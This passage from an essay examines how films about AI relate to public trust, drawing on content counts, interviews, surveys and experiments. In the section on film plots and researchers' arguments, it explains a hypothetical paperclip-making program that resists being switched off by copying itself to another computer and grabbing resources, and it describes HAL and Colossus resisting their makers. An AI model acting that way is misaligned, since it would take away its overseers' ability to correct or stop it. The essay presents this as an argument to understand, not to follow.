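| Kurpicz-Briki, on Hammele's study | 71 Western films | 29 films (41%) | Liberation of an AI (21 films), relationships (20 films) |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | 34 films and series with social robots | Slightly less common | Sociable robots slightly more common |
| Peiro and colleagues | Synopses of 113 films | 27% of the classified text | AI as a support (22%), four other themes (51%) |

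The figures from Peiro and colleagues are the hardest to interpret because they are shares of text, not films. A series with many chases and long synopses therefore counts for more than a quiet film about a household robot. The "antagonist" group, whose typical words include "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", draws much of its text from the *Terminator* series, and the "support" group comes mainly from *Star Wars*. The smallest group, with 8% of the text, includes *Colossus* and *WarGames* and has "soviet", "president" and "military" among its typical words. Superpower rivalry thus seems to be a minor but lasting theme in AI films.

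Stories about AI are also more often about domestic life than their reputation suggests. *The Pygmalion effect in AI* (Mateo Sanguino, 2025) analysed the titles and synopses of 415 films listed under AI in the Internet Movie Database. The word "family" appeared 46 times and "war" 20 times. This suggests that many of these films are not about the fate of humanity, although the count doesn't show whether the families love their robots or flee them.

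The share of villains among AI characters in films seems to have stayed near one half for 70 years, according to Stat Significant. However, AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. Audiences therefore see more hostile machines than they used to, and more friendly ones too.

The kind of threat has changed more. In Hammele's films from the 1970s to the 1990s, dangerous machines rely mainly on toughness or physical strength, while those of the 2010s are more likely to use cunning, manipulation or computer networks. Ava and the Entity both fit this pattern. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* describes a study of more than 50 films. It found that the technology behind the stories changed, from video games in the 1980s to the internet in the 1990s, but the fear of AI stayed much the same.

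Counting films is a limited measure because it gives a forgotten film the same weight as a famous one. Hermann, who writes about science fiction and politics, notes that even people who have never seen *The Terminator* can hardly avoid references to it. But *Star Wars*, with its loyal robots, is also famous, so weighting films by fame would not clearly increase the share of hostile AI.

Dividing films by whether their AI is hostile or helpful also misses the mistrust that a film with good AI can create toward the companies that make it. In Hammele's 21 liberation films, the AI is good and human beings are a danger to it. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a giant corporation makes artificial people for hazardous work and gives them only four years to live. A viewer may leave such a film feeling sorry for the machines but suspicious of the company.

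### Film plots and researchers' arguments

According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), serious writers on loss of control stress the danger of AI that is indifferent to people, while critics often attack film plots as if they were the researchers' theories. Researchers who worry about loss of control seldom argue that AI will hate people.

The best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose a program runs a factory and expects to make a million paperclips a year for ten years. If the manager switches it off tonight, it will make none of them. A program that always chooses the plan leading to the most paperclips will therefore try to keep running, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. It does not need to fear death or dislike the manager to do this. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a machine that is switched off can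 rarely achieve anything. More money, materials and computing power also help with most goals, so the program has a reason to take those too.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a very capable machine might understand that people don't want it to turn the world into paperclips and do so anyway.

HAL and Colossus come close to this argument. Each has a task from its makers, pursues it in a way they did not intend and resists when they try to intervene. Skynet shares the resistance to shutdown, but its story contains three things that the argument does not need:

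- **Malice.** Skynet's robots hunt down survivors, whereas the paperclip program harms people only because they are in its way or made of useful material.
- **A body.** A film-maker needs something to show, but a program can copy itself or move money without arms and legs. Real AI is "almost never humanoid", as Partnership on AI's *15 AI movies to add to your summer watchlist* points out.
- **Sudden consciousness.** Skynet turns dangerous when it becomes self-aware. The paperclip program only has to choose plans by their results, and it could do so without any feelings or experiences.

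Less famous works may be closer to the researchers' argument. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to recall important decisions by AI characters in 824 works and label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of them. The most common reasons were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), calculations that sacrifice some people for a greater good (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and malice was not among the ten most common reasons.

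These percentages are rough because the model worked from memory. Its answers included errors, such as that Skynet attacked to save the planet, when in the film Skynet is protecting itself. The 824 works also include 95 scientific books. A more striking result is that fictional machines made the choice people approve of only 21.2% of the time. However, that figure is based on just six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.*, so it is weak evidence about science fiction as a whole.

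Some researchers reject the argument about loss of control itself. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) considers its assumptions unlikely and expects greater intelligence to help machines avoid accidents and learn about ethics. Sermanet and colleagues offer some evidence for this view. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model since replaced by newer ones, on dilemmas from fiction, including the paperclip machine's. Its judgments of the possible actions agreed with those of human raters 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when given the best set of written rules. They conclude that a machine with broad intelligence is unlikely to misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip machine does.

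The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, agreement without written rules fell to 23.3%. The test used only three raters, and the model had already learned about the stories in training. Recognising the right answer is also different from acting on it, and Bostrom's argument is about machines that know what people want but pursue something else.

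Plots and theories resemble each other partly because scientists and storytellers have long worked together. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, advised the makers of *2001*. So did the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 about machines that design ever more intelligent machines. Ideas have also passed from fiction to research. Baker credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with proposing the "singularity", the point at which machines become more intelligent than humans. Computing researchers mention fictional robots too, but mostly in a neutral or hopeful way, according to *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019).

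### Distraction or illustration

Hermann, quoted in doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that humanoid robots and conscious machines draw attention away from the present risks of AI. Someone worried about a robot army may overlook a program that wrongly rejects her loan application. Baker notes that popular films about AI rarely deal with how a society adapts to the technology or how far to regulate it.

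Defenders of science fiction reply that people need images to help them think about new technologies. The film scholar behind simifilm asks where else we should get our ideas about them, and describes the genre as a large stock of images of possible futures. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* criticizes films but accepts that some stories have greatly improved our understanding of AI and its risks. The scene in which HAL refuses to open the door explains resistance to shutdown in a minute or two, and viewers can follow it without knowing the paperclip-maximizer argument.

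Americans seem to think of jobs and privacy before robot armies, which weakens Hermann's objection. Some films are also about risks that already exist. The characters in *Minority Report* live under constant surveillance, and its hero has to run from the police because of a prediction. Hermann's objection applies better to the way journalists use films. She notes that they often illustrate articles about AI with the *Terminator* robot, whatever the AI does.

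## How people use fiction when they think about AI

About half of the AI characters in films are villains, but audiences know the characters are invented. Researchers have proposed several ways a story could still affect what someone thinks of a real technology, and each leads to a different prediction.

### Four routes from story to opinion

Cultivation is the theory that long, repeated exposure to a kind of story makes its picture of the world seem true. The communications researcher George Gerbner developed it to explain the effects of television. In the standard example, people who watch a lot of television violence come to overestimate how common violence is, although no single programme persuades them.

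Suppose that Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, has watched robot films every month since childhood, while a colleague of the same age and schooling watches only cookery programmes. If cultivation theory is right, Ruth should think a machine uprising is more likely than her colleague does, and the difference should be larger the more films she has seen. But cultivation depends on stories that agree with each other, and fictional AI is friendly about as often as it is hostile. After years of such films, Ruth might be more convinced that AI resembles a person than that it is dangerous.

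Transportation is absorption in a story, which some psychologists think lowers resistance to what the story implies. A viewer absorbed in the scene where HAL refuses to open the door is not looking for flaws in the plot. One film could be enough to change a viewer's attitude to AI, in a direction that depends on the film. If transportation matters, absorbed viewers should change their minds more than distracted viewers of the same film, and a film about a lovable robot should make them more trusting. SciComm Bites' *The Power of Once Upon A Time* makes the related claim that involving, realistic-seeming stories can shape attitudes to science even among people with little interest in it.

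The third route is ease of recall. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An AI takeover has never happened, but films supply vivid examples of one. If ease of recall matters, reminding Ruth of *The Terminator* just before asking her about AI should make her rate disaster as more likely, even if she last saw the film 20 years ago. The effect should shrink as she gains other examples of AI, such as the chatbot she uses.

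Fiction can also serve as shorthand in conversation. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) explains the sociologist William Gamson's 1992 argument that media content gives people material to use when they talk, alongside their own experience and what they hear from others, but does not fix what they think. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) describes people using book and film titles as shorthand. Saying "like *The Terminator*" is quicker than explaining loss of control. If fiction is only shorthand, people who mention films should be no more worried than people who don't, and the same titles should turn up on both sides of an argument.

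The first three routes could make people mistrust AI, but shorthand mainly helps them express a view they already hold. Counting film references therefore cannot show that films cause mistrust. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator* in an interview about the AP-NORC poll, might have got his fear from the film or might have used it to describe a fear he already had.

### The imagination gap

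To study how people use fiction to talk about AI, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They left out students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

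Interviewers asked the students to imagine a very negative long-term future involving robots and AI, and a positive one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. The separation matters because a person can describe a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

The students readily described bad futures, and drew on films to do so. One pictured everything in flames and people fleeing from robots, and added that the scene probably came from a film whose title he did not know. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One student, asked for a negative future, answered only, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand in this way and left the interviewer to fill in the rest.

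Students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for cures for diseases, better schools or robots that would do dangerous jobs, but most gave few details. They mentioned only a handful of positive examples from fiction, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*. Most often they imagined a more comfortable version of the present, in which machines cook, clean and wash the dishes. Some described a good future at length, drawing on their own ideas, news about AI, games or the peaceful opening scenes of films.

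Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. More than half of the students said that the negative future was easier to talk about. One reason they gave was that a world where everyone is happy offers little drama, so there are fewer stories about it.

People who had little to do with science fiction also referred to films. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Some knew the plots only from internet jokes or from friends. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Researchers who compare viewers of a film with non-viewers may therefore underestimate its influence, because many non-viewers know the story too.

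Few students took the films as predictions. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought the films greatly exaggerated problems that could be real in a milder form. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so one-sided that they became more positive about AI.

The students gave the robot war a low probability and thought the vaguer future of helpful household machines more achievable. If they had judged likelihood only by how readily a future came to mind, they should have expected the war, so their answers count against a simple version of the ease-of-recall explanation. Ease of recall may still have made the milder problems seem more likely, since the students did not dismiss the films completely. The interviews cannot show how likely those problems would have seemed to someone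 who had never heard of *The Terminator*.

#### After ChatGPT

Many of the students interviewed before ChatGPT had used nothing more advanced than a digital assistant such as Siri, which several did not regard as real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. Many of those interviewed in 2024–25 had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair decisions by AI. The earlier students had often assumed that machines could not be truly creative, while some of the later ones feared that AI was already taking over artistic work.

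This change fits the prediction that new examples weaken the influence of old ones. It also fits national surveys in the United States, in which people think of jobs and privacy before rebellious machines. But experience of AI did not make everyone think less of the films. Some students felt that chatbots showed how much the films exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation.

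#### What 60 interviews can show

Long interviews are good for showing how people reason. One student thought at once of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided on reflection that nothing like them would happen. A survey could have counted the students who feared AI, but it would probably have missed this reasoning.

Interviews with 60 students are a poor guide to how common such reasoning is. Vicsek and Pinter did not draw a random sample, and they say their results cannot be generalised statistically. Young, educated people may fear AI less than others, and may have seen more stories about terrible futures. Hungary's culture may also limit how well the results apply elsewhere, although the students named no Hungarian science fiction and drew mainly on Hollywood. The two sets of interviews involved different students, which could explain some of the change between them.

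It is unclear whether science fiction causes the imagination gap, because people may find disasters easier to describe than happiness whatever films they have seen. Researchers could check by asking the same questions about a technology that features in few disaster films, such as new building materials. If the gap were just as wide, films about AI would not explain it. The wording of the questions may also have widened the gap, since asking for a "very negative" future with robots in it could easily make people think of films.

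The imagination gap does not amount to mistrust either. The students described possible futures, and someone can picture a machine dictatorship while trusting AI companies to prevent it. Vicsek and Pinter worry more about the gap's effect on politics. They argue that people who cannot picture a good future with AI are left to react to harms instead of working towards something they want. One remedy they suggest is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps towards it.

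### Critical readers or frightened ones

Scientists and officials often believe that frightening stories make the public afraid. In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Kitzinger (2010) examined interviews, official documents and media reports in which scientists and officials blamed science fiction for public resistance to new technologies. She found little strong evidence for many of these claims. She also objected to using these claims as an alibi, because it lets experts dismiss public concerns as irrational without answering them.

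Kitzinger's objection draws on research with audiences. For their 2008 paper, Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (the engineering of extremely small structures). Participants named more than 40 books and films, from *Frankenstein* to *Star Trek*, but the technology they linked most closely with fiction was not the one they feared most.

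| Technology | Role of fiction in the discussions | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Often the first source that people recalled, and sometimes the only one | Lowest |
| Stem cells and cloning | Many film references, but news reports came first | In between |
| GM crops | Few specific stories, even after prompting | Highest |

Participants laughed at stories of nanotechnology in which tiny robots overrun the world, and took the medical uses in *Star Trek* more seriously. Nanotechnology did not worry them most, although it should have if science fiction simply frightened people. Their worries about GM crops had more to do with powerful companies, the countryside and past food scandals than with science fiction. However, three technologies are too few for a general rule, and people may have worried less about nanotechnology because they had heard little about it.

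Participants also used fiction in ways that the frightened-audience view does not predict. "Frankenstein foods" was a slogan against GM crops, but one woman said it always made her laugh because it was so ridiculous. A man who had seen *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a scientist tries to produce another Hitler, objected only to the choice of person to clone. People who took a story's warning seriously usually supported it with real events, such as the harm done by the drug thalidomide or the atrocities in Nazi Germany. Only one group clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and had learned about human cloning from films.

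The main weakness of this evidence is that people like to appear sensible. Most participants presented themselves as able to tell fact from fiction, and some believed that films misled only other people, such as children. Hughes and Kitzinger recognise this problem, so they also studied how participants used stories in argument. The Budapest interviews illustrate the problem, since seven students denied an influence that their own examples suggested.

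People can judge fiction critically and still be influenced by it. The Budapest students judged the films sensibly but had few other pictures of the future. Both sets of discussions are evidence against the claim that most people absorb a plot and then expect it to happen. Neither rules out a weaker effect on mood or on which risks people notice, which would take experiments and large surveys to measure.

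People can also make the mistake of dismissing a fear because it resembles a film, and Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this may lead them to ignore real concerns about AI. Someone who says that a capable program might resist being switched off can expect a joke about *The Terminator*, even if her example is a program that runs a paperclip factory. Science fiction could therefore reduce people's worry about loss of control as well as increase it.

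### Film references in politics

Politicians and campaigners also use fiction, often deliberately. Mulkay (1996), in *Frankenstein and the Debate Over Embryo Research*, studied press reports and parliamentary records of Britain's 1980s debate about experiments on human embryos. People in the debate used negative images from science fiction, but they could also rework those images for other purposes.

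The campaign against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision, is a closer case. Its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, sounds like a film title, and in 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". An observer might conclude that films had inspired the campaigners.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), which explored the link between popular culture and global policy. She noted that scholars often asserted this link but rarely studied it with observational data. Interviews and visits like these can document how campaigners talk about films and what they believe about their own motives. They are weaker evidence of the motives themselves, because campaigners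 who want diplomats to take them seriously have a reason to play down any influence of *The Terminator*.

In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) pointed out that Hollywood offers many kinds of armed robot, and asked why the murderous uprising had become the best-known image in politics. She suspected that people were already uneasy about letting machines decide to kill, and so picked out the stories that matched. This was a conjecture, but it deserves attention because film references and worry would be correlated whether the films caused the worry or the worry led people to cite the films. Carpenter and Young later reported that killer-robot films had no measurable effect on people who were not fans of them.

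US defence officials also refer to popular culture. Reynolds (2023) calls these references "rhetorical repertoires" that help officials explain what is at stake with AI. For example, a general might try to reassure an audience by saying that the army is not building Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films.

#### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the most famous story of a film changing policy, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether someone could really break into a military computer, as happens in the film. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive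 on the security of government computers.

The screening and the directive are documented. The conversation is an anecdote based on the memories of people who were there, and the claim that the film led to the directive is inferred from the order of events. Experts had warned about insecure computers since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had advised the film's writers, according to Kaplan. If the story is true, the film brought a well-founded warning to the president's attention, but that warning was about intruders, not about a computer that escapes human control.

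#### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first of the two films about the Entity, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

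The claim that the film influenced Biden rests on an anecdote that one aide, Reed, told reporters while the White House was promoting the order. Reed did not say that the film was the reason for the order. He also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how AI can copy a voice. The film may have made an existing concern more vivid, but it cannot have started the policy, because Biden's staff had published a set of AI principles, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in October 2022, nine months before the film came out.

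## Whether watching AI fiction changes attitudes

Surveys and experiments offer little evidence that AI fiction makes the public mistrust AI. People who watch a lot of science fiction are not generally more hostile to AI than other people, and in some surveys they are more enthusiastic about it. Experimenters have shown that a film can change how clearly viewers picture a machine, but they have found it harder to change whether viewers accept it. Much of this research is small or predates ChatGPT, and it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of watching robot films over a lifetime.

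### What people say influenced them

In *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 computer science and humanities students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5% named science fiction films as a primary influence on their views of AI.

Self-reports of influence are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. A student can report that she has seen *The Terminator* and that she worries about AI, but she cannot observe whether one led to the other, because she doesn't know what she would think if she had never seen the film. She has to guess, and a questionnaire about science fiction makes the film an obvious guess. Other people underestimate the influence, like the Budapest students who denied being influenced by science fiction but brought it up unprompted.

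Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans where they got their information about AI (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Entertainment was one of the listed answers, and 46% chose it, almost as many as chose the news. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI, without suggesting any answers (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Only 11% mentioned science fiction. Most of the others mentioned robots, computers or technology in general.

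Even if two-thirds of the Jammu students did get their views from films, the films may not have made them mistrustful. The students were hopeful about AI in health care and automation but worried about misuse and loss of control. Films could have encouraged the hope, the worry or both.

### Viewers who find screen AI realistic

Researchers can compare the opinions of people with different information sources or media habits instead of asking people to explain their own. Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news, by about the same amount. If films were a special source of fear, the difference should have been largest for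 a takeover, which is a more common subject in films than in the news.

Nader and colleagues report that people who considered AI in entertainment realistic were 1.3 times more likely than those who did not to believe that AI could take over the world, and 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic about its future. Both figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities.

The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. Among the respondents who found screen AI realistic, 108 believed that AI could take over the world and 347 did not. Among those who found it unrealistic, the numbers were 33 and 142. The odds ratio is therefore

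(108 / 347) ÷ (33 / 142) = 0.311 ÷ 0.232 ≈ 1.3

In the first group, 24% held the belief, compared with 19% in the second. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of these percentages because the belief is uncommon, but it can be much larger than that ratio when a belief is common. For example, optimism has an odds ratio of 2.8 but was only 1.3 times as common in the first group (83%) as in the second (64%).

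The table gives percentages calculated from the counts that Nader and colleagues published. The last two rows leave out people who took neither side on those questions.

| View of AI | Found screen AI realistic | Found it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
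| Optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| Could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |

The difference in belief in a takeover is the smallest of the five and the least certain. Nader and colleagues report that a result like theirs would arise by chance only about 5 times in 1,000, but a standard test on the published counts gives about 190 times in 1,000. Their figure may be lower because their test also included the nearly 600 respondents who took no side on realism, whom the published counts omit.

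On the whole, people who found AI on screen realistic were more hopeful about AI than others. They were also less likely to expect it to replace jobs or monitor people, two of the most common fears in current polls. If realistic-seeming fiction caused these opinions, it would mostly have reduced mistrust.

The films and shows that people found realistic help explain this. More than half of respondents called the AI in *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, but only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* series. The most common view of each of the first three was that it portrayed AI as a mix of good and bad. *Her* is a love story, so it makes sense that someone who thinks of it when asked about realism can imagine feeling affection for an AI.

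### Reverse causation

A viewer needs an opinion about real AI to judge whether a film shows it realistically. Suppose that Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, already believes that a computer program could seize control of weapons. She will find *The Terminator* more realistic than a colleague who thinks this impossible does. Her belief shaped her judgment of the film, and a researcher who overlooked this reverse causation would blame the film for a belief it did not create.

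Age, sex and schooling could also explain part of the pattern in the table. Nader and colleagues found that men, younger people and more educated people were more optimistic about AI and more open to an emotional relationship with one. They did not adjust for these traits when comparing the two groups.

Reverse causation can even hide a harmful effect of films. People who love technology probably watch more science fiction than other people do. If their average opinion of AI started at 8 out of 10 and everyone else's at 6, years of robot films could lower the enthusiasts' average to 7, and a survey would still show that science fiction fans like AI more than other people do. A careless reader would conclude that the films had improved the fans' opinion.

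Several surveys have found that science fiction fans tend to favour new technology. Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to support using AI in agriculture. American viewers of science fiction also tend to be more supportive of speculative technologies, such as copying a human mind to a computer. People who pay more attention to the genre see both more benefits and more risks in human gene editing. Fans may simply have thought more about new technology than other people, in which case their enthusiasm is little evidence of how the films affected them.

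### The same people six months apart

Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by interviewing the same people twice. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 members of a probability panel how often they watched science fiction and whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. They combined the three answers about AI into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive). Six months later they asked 1,205 of the same people the AI questions again.

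Brewer and colleagues found that frequent viewers of science fiction did not become less supportive of AI than people who started with the same score but seldom watched, as they should have if science fiction turns people against AI. Each step up a four-step viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, went with a rise of 0.02 points in support, after the researchers adjusted for the first score and for traits such as politics, religion, age and education.

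That figure has a standard error of 0.03, so the true value probably lies between a fall of 0.04 and a rise of 0.08 per step. Even with the largest fall in that range, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would have ended up only about 0.12 points below someone who hardly watched any. By comparison, people who followed technology news nearly every day gained about 0.3 points on those who seldom followed it.

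The March answers also count against the idea that fiction frightens people. Frequent viewers of science fiction were no less supportive of AI than other people at the start. They were more likely to mention a film or series when they said what came to mind, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned fiction were about as supportive of AI as those who didn't. These results fit the idea that people use film titles mainly as shorthand.

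The link between watching science fiction and support for AI varied with people's other sources of information. Watching more science fiction went with growing support among people who followed technology news closely, but with falling support among those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues. Perhaps people who discuss frightening films together become more worried, while news about useful products leads viewers to remember the helpful robots. However, these combinations mattered little overall. Including them let the researchers explain 49.3% of the variation in final scores, up from 48.5%.

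Six months is a short time to look for cultivation, the slow effect of long exposure. If Ruth became wary of AI by watching *The Terminator* at 12, her wariness would have lowered both her scores and would not show up as a change. But an effect that had built up over decades should have made frequent viewers less supportive than other people in March, and they were not. The main remaining doubts are that enthusiasts may watch more science fiction, which could hide such an effect, and that support for AI research is not the same as trust in AI companies.

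### Labels, lists and pictures

Experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation, and the cheapest ones change only a few words in a questionnaire.

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused it of using its name to frighten people. Carpenter tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". Any difference in their opposition to the weapons was within the margin of error. Using the campaign's name did not change support for a ban either. Nearly 40% strongly opposed the weapons, so Carpenter concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear that people already had.

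The experiment rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of six percentage points, so the label could have shifted opinion by two or three points without being detected. The label may also have made little difference because weapons that choose their own targets remind people of *The Terminator* whatever a pollster calls them.

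Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether reminding people of films changes their views on autonomous weapons. According to their article for Good Authority, a political science website, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half of the sample received the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half after. If ease of recall affected their views, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons, but across the whole sample there was no significant difference.

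The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they had received the list first. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the list first or later, so the list may well have caused the extra opposition among these fans. Their greater opposition in general could have other causes, because being a fan was not randomly assigned. Results for a small part of a sample also need repeating, since comparing several groups will sometimes produce a difference by chance.

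Fans of science fiction thus seem more opposed than other people to autonomous weapons but no more opposed to AI research. These findings are compatible, because a fan can want AI to discover medicines and still think *The Terminator* is a good argument against letting it fire missiles. However, if fiction affects views of autonomous weapons but not of AI in general, it cannot explain much of the mistrust that national polls record.

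Pictures from films have also had little effect on their own. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Some respondents saw pictures of menacing film AIs such as Skynet, while others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. The pictures did not change respondents' opinions about developing, funding or banning AI.

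The pictures may have mattered in combination with words. Brewer and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report that support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing film AI beside a text that presented AI as a danger, and highest among those who saw a harmless robot beside a text about progress. Film images might therefore strengthen a warning that someone is already reading, which would make them more useful to campaigners and newspaper editors than to film-makers who wanted to change people's minds.

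### Showing people a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues invited students to watch a complete film, a much longer exposure than a picture of Skynet. They questioned the students immediately afterwards and again about two weeks later. After excluding people who already knew the films or missed the second questionnaire, they had 56 participants, with an average age of 21.

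Each student watched one of two films from 2012, assigned at random. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists set out to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films of about the same length, set in the near future, but only the first has a humanlike robot.

The students then rated statements about robots that care for old people, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored 1.0 points higher on having a clear idea of what such robots could do, but only 0.16 points higher on willingness to use one. The second difference is well within the range chance could produce (standard error 0.25). Two weeks later the differences were almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.12.

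Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film made robots more acceptable indirectly, in three steps. It gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their own principles, by 0.38 points for each extra point of clarity. Students who felt this were more willing to use the robots, by 0.79 points for each extra point of fit. Multiplying the three numbers gives the indirect effect:

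1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.70, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Two weeks later, the estimate was 0.32.

The weakness of this argument is that the experiment randomized only which film the students saw, not whether they had a clear idea of robots or felt comfortable with them. Someone who already liked robots might find it easier to think of jobs for them, so reverse causation could explain the second and third steps even within an experiment. The measures also overlap, since a student who is reluctant to imagine robots caring for old people will naturally be less willing to use one.

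The overall difference in willingness, which was close to zero, is better evidence because it compares the two randomly chosen groups directly. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology can put some people off, which would cancel out part of the gain. They also accept that the sample may have been too small to reveal an overall effect. With 56 people, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the film raised willingness by at least about 0.7 points.

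The experiment also tested transportation, the theory that absorbed viewers are easier to persuade. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed in *Robot and Frank* did not respond to it differently. These results do not support the theory, but the experiment had too few participants to refute it.

The robot in *Robot and Frank* is friendly, so the results cannot show how a film about a hostile AI such as Skynet would affect attitudes. Appel and colleagues expect that stories in which technology punishes human pride would have worse effects. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did. If friendly stories make robots more acceptable and hostile stories make them less so, these effects could largely cancel out across a population, since about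 half of AI characters in films are friendly.

### Dystopian fiction and trust in institutions

A related study, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018), tested whether dystopian fiction, in which people live under cruel governments or in ruined societies, changes what people think of politics. Its three experiments included 272 adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and more than 700 young people from US universities.

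In the first experiment, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series of novels about young rebels, and then watched scenes from the film version. Others read and watched nothing. According to Jones and Paris, the stories raised by about eight percentage points the share who thought political violence could be justified.

The second experiment tested whether violent scenes alone could explain this result. Participants who watched a dystopian film became significantly more willing to justify political violence, but those who watched violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are about car chases and crime, did not. In the third experiment, some participants read and watched real news about anti-government protests in Thailand, which included tear gas, injuries and armed police. The news had little effect, while dystopian fiction again raised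 support for violence by seven to eight points.

These are the clearest signs that fiction can change people's political opinions, at least briefly. Participants' opinions moved toward the story's lesson that ordinary people are right to rebel. But Jones and Paris found no evidence that dystopian fiction, in which governments oppress and kill their citizens, reduced political trust or people's belief that they could influence politics.

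A film about a ruthless AI company might likewise leave viewers' trust in real AI companies unchanged but make them more willing to support strong action against those companies. An important weakness of this comparison is that a story could influence people's views of AI companies more easily than their views of their government. Most adults have years of experience of their government and may hold firm views about it, but many know little about the companies that build AI.

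### What a decisive study would need

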